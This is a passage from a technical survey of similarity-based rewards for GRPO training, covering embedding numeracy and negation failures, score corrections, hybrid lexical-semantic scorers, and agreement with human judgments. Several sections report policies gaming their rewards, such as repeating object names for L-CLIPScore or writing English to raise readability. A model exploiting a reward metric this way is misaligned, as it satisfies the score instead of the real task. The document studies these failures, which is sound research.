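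*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. The models chose the right answer 54% of the time. A similarity reward has an easier task, because it compares an answer with a reference that already contains the right number. Still, a policy trained on embedding cosine would get little guidance on dosages, dates or prices.

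These problems are worse in longer texts. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) compared foreign-language texts with their English translations and with altered translations in which one sentence had changed. Accuracy was about 15% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences. In this cross-language test, negation was the easiest change to detect, and opposites and swapped roles were harder. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an extreme example. Two versions of a long sentence about grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available", had a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98.

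Better encoders may reduce these errors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports large gains on negation tests after fine-tuning an encoder on synthetic examples, and Cao improves results by giving more weight to the dimensions that respond to negation. Cao also notes that the problem persists partly because the usual rating scale for sentence similarity mostly measures shared topic, so a model can score well while largely ignoring the word "not".

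### Why the cosines crowd together

Embedding cosines also tend to fall in a narrow band. For the E5 family of models, Cao found cosines between 0.6 and 1 even for pairs that people rated as almost entirely dissimilar. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, which pushes their cosines higher.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose every text's vector has unit length and consists of a common part of length $c$, the same for all texts, plus a part of its own. If $u$ is the cosine between the individual parts of two texts, then

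$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_1,\mathbf{v}_2)=c^2+(1-c^2)\,u.$$

With $c=0.9$, two texts whose individual parts have nothing in common ($u=0$) still have a cosine of 0.81, so the scores of good and bad answers must all fall between 0.81 and 1.

Under this model, the cosine is $u$ scaled and shifted by constants. GRPO cancels both the scaling and the shift, so the narrow band doesn't by itself weaken the training signal. BERTScore's own correction subtracts the average score $b$ of random sentence pairs and divides by $1-b$. This is also a constant shift and scaling, so it leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged if BERTScore is the only reward. Three recent papers apply corrections that can change the advantages.

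### Three corrections and their effect on GRPO

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. They subtract the output's similarity to an average vector $\mathbf{v}_{\text{avg}}$, computed from texts in their dataset, and multiply by 4 to spread the result over roughly 0 to 1:

$$R_{\text{sim}}=4\big[\cos(\mathbf{v}_y,\mathbf{v}_{y^*})-\cos(\mathbf{v}_y,\mathbf{v}_{\text{avg}})\big].$$

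The subtracted term depends on the output $y$, so it varies within a group rather than shifting every reward equally. It lowers the reward for generic outputs that resemble everything in the dataset. If the team had instead subtracted the *reference's* similarity to the average, the term would be the same for every output in the group and GRPO would cancel it.

Because of the subtraction, a perfect copy of the reference no longer gets the highest possible reward. If the reference has a cosine of 0.80 with the average vector, a copy gets 4 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.80. An output with a cosine of 0.985 with the reference and 0.684 with the average would get 1.20. The formula therefore favors outputs that go past the reference, further from the average. Real text may not be able to reach such vectors, and Pappone and colleagues report that their rewards stayed between 0 and 1.

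*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, a 2026 paper on teaching a model Tibetan, sets a threshold $\tau$ and stretches what lies above it:

$$R_{\text{sim}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s\le\tau\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s>\tau.\end{cases}$$

If every output in a group lies above the threshold, the formula only shifts and scales the rewards by constants, so the advantages don't change. If every output lies below it, all rewards are 0 and the similarity score contributes no signal. Only a group with outputs on both sides of the threshold gets new advantages, because the formula gives all its weaker outputs the same reward of 0.

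Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, raises the cosine to a power, after replacing negative values with 0:

$$R=\big(\max(0,\ s)\big)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=4.$$

The power keeps the order of the outputs but widens the gaps at the top relative to those at the bottom.

The next table applies the three formulas to one group of four outputs. The average-vector correction uses assumed cosines with the average vector, 0.62 for each of the first three outputs and 0.72 for the fourth, which is a more generic text. The threshold is 0.85.

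| Cosine with reference | Advantage, no correction | Average vector subtracted | Threshold | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −1.39 | −0.96 | −0.73 | −1.33 |
| 0.84 | −0.28 | +0.58 | −0.73 | −0.33 |
| 0.86 | +0.28 | +1.35 | −0.24 | +0.22 |
| 0.90 | +1.39 | −0.96 | +1.70 | +1.44 |

Subtracting the average vector moves the best output's score down to one of the two lowest. The threshold gives almost all the positive advantage to the top output. Raising the cosines to the fourth power changes little here, because $s^4$ is nearly straight between 0.8 and 0.9. It has more effect when the cosines are spread out. For cosines of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, it changes the third output's advantage from +0.45 to −0.07.

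Constant factors matter when similarity is only one part of the reward. Pappone and colleagues add it to rewards for a correct final answer, the right format and visible reasoning. Multiplying similarity by 4 therefore quadruples its weight relative to the other three. The Tibetan paper adds a reward for staying in one language, so dividing by $1-\tau$ also raises the weight of similarity, and a threshold of $\tau = 0.5$ would double it.

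### Training on meaning

Rewards of this kind predate GRPO. In 2019, Wieting and colleagues used semantic similarity to train translation models in *Beyond BLEU*, and Siyao Li and colleagues used BERTScore to train a summarizer. According to Pappone and colleagues, the BERTScore reward outperformed ROUGE.

Plashchinsky tested PGSRM on very small models, GPT-2 with 124 million or 774 million parameters. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the reference answers for five short tasks: mixing colors, giving opposites, naming categories, copying a sentence, and rewriting a happy sentence as a sad one. The comparison runs used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. All runs used PPO for 100,000 outputs each. Unlike GRPO, this PPO setup doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, so the fourth power also changes the size of the updates.

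The semantic reward rose on every task, to around 0.7 or 0.8 for opposites and 0.4 for the sad rewrites, while the all-or-nothing reward stayed near 0. This shows that partial credit helps a small model that almost never hits the exact answer. It is much weaker evidence of quality, because the paper reports each run's progress on its own reward and includes no human evaluation. On the rewriting task, the policy's randomness fell almost to zero while the reward stayed flat, which suggests that the policy had settled on a few stock sentences. Plashchinsky warns that generic or templated responses may score well. On the opposites task, a model that wrongly answers "hot" when the reference is "cold" may get substantial credit from an embedding that places the two words close together.

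The Tibetan paper is a more realistic test. Its policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and the team trained its own encoder on matched Chinese and Tibetan sentences. After brief supervised training of the policy on 5,000 examples, the team used GRPO with the semantic reward to train it on about 90,000 translation examples or 15,000 news headlines. The comparison model used SFT on all the same data.

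| | SFT | Semantic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: BLEU | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Translation: embedding cosine | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Translation: preferred by LLM judge | 59% | 34% |
| Translation: Chinese reading test afterwards | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Headlines: ROUGE-L | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Headlines: embedding cosine | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Headlines: preferred by LLM judge | 35% | 51% |
| Headlines: Chinese reading test afterwards | 44.2 | 45.1 |

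SFT did better on translation by every measure of the translations themselves. For headlines, where many different answers can be good, the judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the model trained on the semantic reward, even though that model scored lower than the SFT model on ROUGE and slightly lower on the cosine it was trained to raise. The cosine therefore did not predict the judge's choice between these two models. No people rated the outputs, so the headline result suggests but does not establish what people would prefer.

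The paper's main claim is that the semantic reward preserved the model's existing skill in Chinese. The reward has a clear advantage over SFT after translation training, but the cause is uncertain because SFT ran for three passes over the data at a learning rate 40 times higher. Gentler SFT might have preserved Chinese too. As evidence against this explanation, the paper reports that the two models' output probabilities on Chinese text had moved a similar average distance from the original model's, with fewer large shifts under the semantic reward.

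An output that mixes Tibetan and Chinese can score well on cosine, because the multilingual encoder gives similar vectors to a sentence and its translation. When the reward combined BLEU and cosine, the final similarity was 0.23 without the single-language check and 0.62 with it. With the check, cosine alone did best, at 0.72, and BLEU alone reached 0.64. This comparison is biased toward the cosine reward, because success was measured with the same cosine.

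### Metrics trained on human ratings

BERTScore and embedding cosine use frozen encoders that were not trained to predict how people rate a model's outputs. BLEURT and COMET, two metrics for machine translation, were trained on human ratings of translations to estimate the rating a person would give. They are similarity scorers in the sense that they compare a translation with a reference, but their training on human ratings makes them closely resemble preference reward models. PrefBERT, a more recent scorer for general answers, is also a trained metric.

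Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, tested BERTScore, which uses a frozen encoder, and BLEURT and COMET, which are trained on human ratings. They searched for small edits to German-to-English translations that lowered a metric's score by more than one standard deviation. They found more than 100,000 such edits across the three metrics and asked people to rate a sample of 2,800 original and edited translations.

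In 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, attack and year of data tested, the edits lowered the metric's score significantly more than the human rating. In one case, changing "a large pot" to "a large casserole" lowered COMET's score by 2.4 standard deviations and the human rating by about 1. The search kept only edits that caused a large drop, so these results show that such errors are easy to find, but not how common they are in ordinary text.

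One attack, which uses a language model to substitute or insert plausible words, succeeded on at least 98% of translations against BERTScore and BLEURT but only about 20% against COMET. Deleting words succeeded on about half of the translations against COMET. BLEURT and COMET, the two trained metrics, were especially weak on edited translations from 2022, the most recent and highest-quality set. Huang and Baldwin suggest that this is because they were trained on ratings of earlier, worse translations. A policy creates the same mismatch as it improves during training, because its outputs become less like the texts the metric was trained on.

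If a scorer penalizes a harmless change of word, GRPO pushes the policy back toward the reference's wording, even though a semantic reward is meant to allow other wordings. If the score barely drops when the meaning is reversed, training does little to discourage the error. Training can also produce text that scores higher than it deserves, as in a case Huang and Baldwin cite where translations were optimized directly for such metrics.

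## Hybrid scorers that combine word overlap and meaning

A *hybrid scorer* combines a lexical scorer and a semantic scorer into one reward, in the hope that each will catch what the other misses.

| Output | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|
| "the dose is 50 mg twice daily" | 0.86 |
| "take 15 mg two times a day" | 0.29 |
| "take 50 mg two times a day" | 0.14 |

Word overlap scores a wrong dose in the reference's wording far above the right dose in new wording. An embedding could narrow that gap because it tolerates paraphrase. But embeddings handle numbers poorly, so it would struggle to separate a paraphrase with the right dose from one with the wrong dose, while ROUGE-L is twice as high for the right one. Word overlap also rewards exact names, and it favors normal grammar and format because references contain the small connecting words in their usual order.

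### Four ways to combine two scores

Let $S$ be the semantic score and $L$ the lexical score, both between 0 and 1. The main forms are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{weighted sum:}\quad & wS+(1-w)L\\
\text{harmonic mean:}\quad & \frac{2SL}{S+L}\\
\text{product:}\quad & S\cdot L\\
\text{gate:}\quad & \tfrac12(S+L)\ \text{if } S\ge t,\ \text{otherwise } \tfrac12 S.
\end{aligned}$$

The gate counts overlap only when the semantic score reaches a threshold $t$. In the next table, the sum uses equal weights and the threshold is 0.4.

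| Output | $S$ | $L$ | Sum | Harmonic mean | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Right meaning, new wording | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Wrong meaning, familiar wording | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Most hybrid scorers use a weighted sum. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) nests one sum inside another. It averages BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L, then combines that average with a clinical accuracy score in a second weighted sum. In a sum, a high score on one part can offset a low score on another, so outputs with different strengths can receive the same total.

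The harmonic mean and the product penalize imbalance between the word-overlap and meaning scores, whichever is lower. *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on designing molecules, uses the geometric mean (the square root of the product, for two scores) because it behaves like a smooth version of taking the lowest score. That suits molecules that must have every property on a list, but it suits text less well because a good answer doesn't need to share words with the reference. The harmonic mean and the product can score a faithful paraphrase with little word overlap as low as an output that shares many words with the reference but has the wrong meaning.

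Only the gate treats the two lopsided outputs differently. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a gate in *GDPO*, rewarding a model for solving math problems correctly and for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. When they instead gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy on a competition benchmark rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

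In math, an exact check can serve as the gate. A cosine threshold is much less reliable, since Frias found one that accepted every altered instruction in the test.

### Why the stated weights mislead

The two scores in a sum rarely vary by the same amount. *Standardizing* a score means subtracting its average over the group of answers to the same prompt, then dividing by its standard deviation in that group.

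| Answer | Cosine | ROUGE-L | Plain sum | Standardized cosine | Standardized ROUGE-L | Sum of standardized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 1.26 | −1.22 | +1.22 | 0 |

Cosine and ROUGE-L rank the three answers in opposite orders. With equal weights, their sum follows the ROUGE-L ranking, because ROUGE-L varies by 0.30 across the answers and cosine by only 0.04. GRPO turns the sums into advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, the same as it would give with ROUGE-L as the only reward. Cosine would need more than 88% of the weight to reverse the order. If both scores are standardized before being added with equal weights, the three answers tie.

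A score's effective weight is therefore its nominal weight times its spread within the group. *MO-GRPO* proves a version of this for large groups. If the parts of a reward vary independently, the correlation between part $i$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that part and $\sigma$ is that of the total. With standard deviations of 0.02 for cosine and 0.15 for ROUGE-L, the correlations are 0.13 and 0.99.

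Switching to a harmonic mean or a product doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the harmonic means are 0.18, 0.39 and 0.55 and the products are 0.09, 0.22 and 0.34, so ROUGE-L still determines the ranking. Both formulas are more sensitive to changes in the lower of the two scores. For answer 2, a small gain in ROUGE-L raises the harmonic mean about 12 times as much as the same gain in cosine. ROUGE-L is usually low even for good open-ended answers, so both formulas strongly reward adding word overlap to answers that may not need it.

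*MO-GRPO* also shows that training on an unbalanced sum of rewards can improve one at the expense of the other. The paper trained small models to translate English into Japanese, adding BLEURT, the trained translation metric, to a readability score that varied more. With Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered BLEURT from 0.65 to 0.60, because the model learned to score well on readability by writing English instead of Japanese. Standardizing each reward separately brought readability to 0.69 and BLEURT to 0.66. An LLM judge preferred those translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary GRPO.

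Standardizing within each group magnifies noise in each score, just as GRPO does with a single reward. Dividing each score by a fixed standard deviation, estimated before training, avoids this. In the Japanese experiments, it worked nearly as well. However, the right constant differs between kinds of text, which can make training unstable.

### A document selector trained on word F1 and BERTScore

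Muttur (2026), in *SRAS*, used a weighted sum to train a document selector, not a text generator. For each question, the policy picks three documents out of eight, and a frozen question-answering model reads them and writes an answer. The reward compares that answer with the reference:

$$R=0.6\cdot\text{relaxed F1}+0.4\cdot\text{BERTScore}.$$

Relaxed F1 measures word overlap, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and common words such as "the". Muttur tried giving it weights of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Lower weights slowed learning, and higher ones led the selector to overfit to particular words.

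The table gives results on 300 test questions. The last column applies the reward formula to each selector's averages.

| Selector | Relaxed F1 | BERTScore | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.118 | 0.834 | 0.405 |
| Trained on labeled documents | 0.132 | 0.851 | 0.420 |
| SRAS | 0.147 | 0.846 | 0.427 |
| Highest cosine with the question | 0.160 | 0.855 | 0.438 |

Cosine ranking, which needs no training, was the best selector on both measures. The table also shows the scaling problem, since relaxed F1 rises by 0.042 between random choice and the best selector, while BERTScore rises by only 0.021. After weighting, these gains add 0.025 and 0.008 to the reward, a ratio of about three to one, although the weights themselves are three to two. These are differences between averages, and the spread within a training batch may differ.

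Muttur's ablation removed one training aid at a time. Without reward shaping, relaxed F1 fell to 0.056, below random choice. Without a supervised warm-up, BERTScore fell to 0.831, and without a curriculum that started with easier questions, relaxed F1 fell to 0.144. No run used relaxed F1 or BERTScore alone as the reward, so the experiment does not show whether combining them works better than using either one. The selector chooses from only 56 possible sets of documents per question and writes no text, so it has little opportunity to exploit the reward through odd wording, as a text generator could.

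On a second test, with questions from SQuAD v2, Muttur reports a BERTScore of 0.85 for SRAS, 0.13 for cosine ranking and 0.10 for random choice. Random choice had scored 0.83 on the first test, so the most likely explanation is that the software subtracted a baseline from some of these scores but not others. The result is weak evidence that SRAS generalizes better.

### A tutor for Italian medical entrance exams

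Pappone and colleagues compared semantic, lexical and hybrid rewards directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 28 Italian textbooks, used SFT on exam questions with explanations written by tutors, and then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with six answers per question. All runs rewarded correctness, format and visible reasoning, but they scored the explanation differently, using embedding cosine (with the average-vector correction), ROUGE-L, both, or an LLM judge.

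Three other language models then compared the explanations in pairs. The team converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. The last column gives the win rate that each rating implies against the SFT model, which was the starting point for the GRPO runs.

| Model | Elo | Implied win rate against SFT model |
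|---|---|---|
| Semantic reward | 1554.4 | 60% |
| Semantic reward plus ROUGE-L | 1542.3 | 58% |
| ROUGE-L reward | 1507.1 | 53% |
| Textbook training only | 1503.8 | 53% |
| Textbook training and SFT | 1484.7 | 50% |
| LLM-judge reward | 1480.6 | 49% |
| Baseline | 1466.8 | 47% |

Pappone and colleagues conclude that adding ROUGE-L slightly hurts, perhaps because pressure to match words weakens the semantic signal. The 12.1-point rating gap is too small to establish that it hurts. The gap implies that the semantic model would win 51.7% of direct comparisons with the hybrid. Ignoring ties, a lead that small would need about 3,300 independent comparisons to reach two standard errors. The paper's error bars are a poor guide to uncertainty because they show only the lowest and highest ratings across three judges or runs.

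Even if the gap is real, word overlap may not be the cause. The team added ROUGE-L to the other rewards without weights, so its influence depended on how much its scores varied. Since GRPO standardizes the total, adding a fifth reward also tends to reduce the influence of the other four, including the one for correct answers. The team acknowledges that rewards with different ranges can affect the total unevenly. A smaller weight on ROUGE-L might have produced a hybrid that beat the semantic reward.

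The semantic reward's advantage over ROUGE-L alone is larger, at 47.3 points, which implies a 57% win rate. Adding the semantic score to ROUGE-L gained 35.2 points. Both results favor including a semantic score, although the judges were language models and may value different things than students do. The models trained with the semantic and ROUGE-L rewards were both about 58% accurate on reasoning questions, so the judges' preference probably reflects how the explanations read.

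A gap of this kind can easily arise by chance. In clinical question answering, *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) combined an LLM judge's score with the overlap in medical concepts between answer and reference. The combination beat the judge's score alone by 3 percentage points on 500 questions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and the paper does not rely on it.

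### Translation, captions and X-ray reports

Other hybrids give clearer evidence that the two kinds of score push a policy toward different outputs. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained translation models with BLEU, with COMETKiwi, or with the plain sum of the two. COMETKiwi is a trained metric that uses the source text instead of a reference. Any output without the required tags received a fixed penalty and no translation score.

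The table gives English-to-Chinese results for the 3-billion-parameter model. XCOMET, another trained metric, uses the reference translation and was not part of any reward.

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.9 | 52.1 | 67.1 |
| BLEU | 33.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| COMETKiwi | 24.3 | 69.8 | 76.9 |
| Sum of both | 36.3 | 65.1 | 72.1 |

Training on BLEU alone more than doubled BLEU but slightly lowered XCOMET. The hybrid improved on BLEU, COMETKiwi and XCOMET, and scored higher on BLEU than the model trained only on BLEU. It also had the best average across the three metrics, 57.8 against 57.0 for the model trained on COMETKiwi alone, but it was trained on two of those metrics. The COMETKiwi model scored almost 5 points higher than the hybrid on XCOMET. XCOMET and COMETKiwi belong to the same family of metrics and may have similar biases, so human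 ratings would be needed to decide which of the two models is better.

In image captioning, including word overlap in the reward protected against a serious failure. Li, Peng and colleagues (*L-CLIPScore*, 2025) trained captioning models on the word-overlap score CIDEr, on an embedding score that compares the caption with the image, or on both with equal weights. In the mixture, the embedding score was the harmonic mean of the caption's similarity to the image and to the reference captions.

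| Reward | BLEU | CIDEr | L-CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 33.9 | 114.5 | 76.3 |
| L-CLIPScore | 18.3 | 47.2 | 82.3 |
| Mixture | 35.4 | 118.7 | 77.7 |

The model trained only on L-CLIPScore began repeating the names of visible objects and stopped writing grammatical captions, even as its L-CLIPScore rose. CIDEr gave these captions low scores because strings of repeated nouns match few of the word sequences in human captions. Here the two scores had different faults, and training on a mixture of them avoided the worst fault of L-CLIPScore.

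Changing the weight on L-CLIPScore from 0.3 to 0.7 made little difference. All these mixtures scored between 77.3 and 78.0 on L-CLIPScore, much closer to the CIDEr model's score than to that of the model trained on L-CLIPScore alone. This is probably because CIDEr varied more between captions and dominated the sum at every weight tested. The paper gives two CIDEr results for equal weights, 118.7 and 115.3. That difference is larger than any difference between the results for different weights, so the experiment cannot identify the best mixture.

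Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond N-grams*, used three groups of scores to train a model to write chest X-ray reports. The first was BLEU, the second combined ROUGE-L and METEOR with a bonus for medical keywords, and the third came from an LLM that compared each report with the reference. On the MIMIC-CXR dataset, training with the LLM score alone gave a ROUGE-L of 0.101, BLEU alone 0.192, the two word-based groups together 0.258, and all three groups 0.271. Because ROUGE-L was part of the reward, this test favors the word-based groups and provides little evidence about clinical accuracy.

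A more useful comparison used RaTEScore, a metric for medical findings that was not in the reward. Gradually moving weight from the word-based scores to the LLM during training gave a RaTEScore of 0.544, compared with 0.525 for fixed equal weights. Overlap isn't enough because a report can score well while contradicting itself. Early in that schedule, one report with a high BLEU-based reward described "diffuse interstitial opacities" but also said that the lungs were clear.

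Some designs give word overlap almost no weight. *VCap* (2026) gives a video caption's surface wording a weight of 0.01. Removing this component lowered the score by 0.61 points on one benchmark and 0.14 on another, less than removing either of the other two components did.

### When both parts read the same reference

Most hybrids of word overlap and embeddings compare the output with one reference, so errors and omissions in the reference affect both parts of the score. Both parts reward an output that repeats a wrong dose from the reference. If the reference omits a side effect, neither part has a basis for rewarding an output that mentions it, however the two are weighted.

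A simple model shows how much a combination can help. Suppose each scorer measures quality with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of the two scores then has an error variance of

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2.$$

Averaging a word-overlap score with a meaning-based score halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated. It removes only a tenth of the variance if the correlation is 0.8, and none if both scores always make the same error.

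Wording can also lead word-overlap and embedding scores to the same error. In the drug-trial example, the false sentence scored 0.86 on ROUGE-L and the faithful paraphrase scored 0.14, and many encoders also rate the false sentence higher. When they do, the false sentence scores higher under any weighted sum, and under the harmonic mean and product too. Even if an encoder ranks the two correctly, with a cosine of 0.95 for the paraphrase and 0.90 for the false sentence, a weighted sum puts the paraphrase first only if cosine has more than 93% of the nominal weight.

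Adding more scores of the same kind mostly counts the same evidence again. BLEU and ROUGE-L, for example, both reward an exact phrase from the reference. Standardizing the scores puts them on the same scale but doesn't remove this double counting. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes RDPO, a method that reduces redundancy among correlated rewards before adding them. This method can stop one feature from dominating the total, but it cannot correct an error that all the scores share.

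The usual evaluation may also miss these errors. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed recent summarization research and found that 79% of papers used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. A model trained on a hybrid of these two metrics could score well on both while repeating every mistake in the references.

A score that uses something other than the reference is more likely to make different errors from reference-based scores. COMETKiwi checks a translation against its source, and L-CLIPScore checks a caption against its image. The reward model in *VCap* uses the video with a reference caption as a guide, and it missed many details without the caption. Requests for advice or stories usually come with no source text or image to check the answer against.

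## How often the scores agree with human choices

We can tell from a similarity score's formula what kinds of mistakes it makes, but we can only learn how often it makes them by comparing it with human judgments of real outputs. In one well-known test, ROUGE agreed with human choices no more often than chance, while in another, BLEU agreed with them almost as often as a trained reward model did.

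### Three tests of validity

The most direct test uses pairs of outputs written for the same prompt. A person picks the better output in each pair, and the *agreement rate* is the share of pairs in which the scorer gives that output the higher score, with 50% expected from random guessing.

Another test correlates the scores with human ratings instead of choices. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) defines *summary-level correlation* as the correlation between scores and human ratings across all the summaries of one document, averaged over documents. Some studies instead pool the outputs for all prompts, which can mislead. If simple factual questions get answers with high BLEU and high ratings, while essay prompts get answers that are low on both, the pooled correlation would be positive even if BLEU ranked the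 answers to each prompt at random.

*System-level correlation* averages each system's scores and ratings over the whole test set, then correlates the averages. Most of the good results for BLEU in Reiter's review were system-level correlations.

*How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?* (2022) points out that rank-based versions of these tests differ only in which pairs they compare. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that the scorer and the humans order the same way minus the share they order differently, so if there are no ties, the agreement rate is $(1+\tau)/2$.

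GRPO compares several answers that the same policy wrote to one prompt, so the closest test is how often the scores agree with human choices between two answers from a single model.

### Converting agreement to correlation

Agreement rates and correlations are easier to compare on one scale. For each pair of outputs, take the difference in score and the difference in quality as a person judges it. If the two differences follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, then

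$$\text{agreement}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}, \qquad r=\sin\!\big(\pi(\text{agreement}-\tfrac12)\big).$$

The formula comes from geometry. Two normal variables with correlation $r$ can be treated as two directions separated by an angle $\theta$ with $\cos\theta=r$, and they have opposite signs in a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of cases. An agreement rate of 57% corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.22, and 74% to about 0.69.

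The conversion assumes no ties and that both differences are roughly bell-shaped. BLEU can violate the second assumption on single answers, because a few chance phrase matches can produce very high scores. Random errors by the human judges also lower $r$.

The correlation $r$ gives a rough idea of how much a scorer can contribute to training. Among eight answers with normally distributed quality, the best is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The answer that the scorer ranks first is on average $1.42\,r$ standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.31 for a scorer that agrees with human choices 57% of the time and 0.98 for one that agrees 74% of the time.

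### Why whole systems are easier to rank

A scorer can rank systems well while ranking single outputs poorly, because averaging cancels random errors. Suppose the average quality of systems has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the quality of outputs from any one system has a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the output's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3.

| What the scorer ranks | Correlation | Agreement |
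|---|---|---|
| Single outputs from one system | 0.32 | 60% |
| Systems, averaged over 100 outputs each | 0.73 | 76% |
| Systems, averaged over 1,000 outputs each | 0.95 | 90% |

The scorer is equally noisy in all three rows. Averaging can't remove a systematic error, though, such as a preference for long outputs.

System-level correlations can also look high because one or two systems are far worse than the rest. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, studied the 2019 round of an annual translation evaluation. BLEU's correlation with human scores was 0.97 across all 22 English-to-German systems, but 0.81 without the two outliers. For English to Kazakh, dropping two outliers lowered it from 0.85 to 0.58. Among German-to-English systems, the correlation was −1 for the four that people ranked highest, but 1 for those ranked second to fifth. Mathur and colleagues warn that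 correlations over so few systems are unstable.

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found the same problem in summarization. When two systems' ROUGE-1 scores differed by less than 0.5 points, ROUGE had almost no relation to which system people rated higher. In the recent papers they surveyed, the average reported improvement on a standard news dataset was 0.5 points.

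### How often people agree with one another

No scorer can match every human choice, because people disagree. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on summaries from a small supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons across the training data and on 66.9% of comparisons of news summaries.

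These rates depend heavily on the pairs being compared, and ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers comparing two summaries from one feedback-trained policy to about 85% for the most proficient labelers comparing a supervised model's summary with the human-written reference. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute such variation largely to how much the two texts differ in quality. The votes split 11 to 11 on one pair from the same dataset and 22 to 0 on another.

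Some of the disagreement is noise rather than a real difference in taste. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, and researchers who discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time.

A scorer can agree with a labeler more often than a second labeler does, because the second labeler also makes errors. The agreement rate between two labelers is not a ceiling for scorers, though it is often treated as one. Under the normal model, if two labelers agree 72% of the time, a perfect scorer, which captures only what labelers have in common, would agree with either one 79% of the time. For the news summaries, where two labelers agree 66.9% of the time, a perfect scorer would reach about 75%. Individual labelers matched the combined choice of a group of other labelers 74.5% of the time on news, which fits this estimate, though the standard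 error is almost 7 points.

### ROUGE on summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE on pairs of summaries sampled from the same model at the same temperature, so a scorer could not do well by detecting which model was better. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with a single labeler. "Copying" picks the summary that repeats more of the source text.

| Scorer | Reddit, supervised model | Reddit, feedback-trained model | News, supervised model |
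|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Longer summary wins | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| Copying | 56.4% | 52.7% | 49.6% |

All the models in the table have 6.7 billion parameters. On the supervised model's Reddit summaries, ROUGE agreed with human choices no more often than a rule of picking the longer summary. On news, ROUGE did 7 points worse than that rule, while the reward model, which had never trained on news, agreed with human choices nearly as often as a human did.

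ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell from 57% to 50% on summaries from the feedback-trained model, and Stiennon and colleagues conclude that ROUGE fails to track quality as models improve. But labelers also found these summaries harder to tell apart, and their agreement with each other fell from 71% to 60%. If the summaries were closer in quality and nothing else changed, including the size of labelers' and scorers' random errors, then under the normal model ROUGE's agreement would fall to about 53% and the reward model's to about 60%. The actual figures, 50% and 62%, are both within two standard errors of those predictions, so closer pairs may explain much of the drop.

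On the better model's outputs, ROUGE was not detectably better than chance at predicting human choices, but the reward model was still somewhat useful. A policy trained on ROUGE faces the same problem if training makes its answers both better and more alike.

### BLEU on chatbot answers

Five years later, Chang and colleagues obtained a much better result in *BLEUBERI*, which encouraged them to train models on BLEU. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They removed ties and any conversation with a prompt or answer shorter than 10 words or longer than 512 tokens, then sampled about 900 of the rest. The dataset has no reference answers, so nine language models wrote them. Some of those models refused certain prompts, which left 889 conversations.

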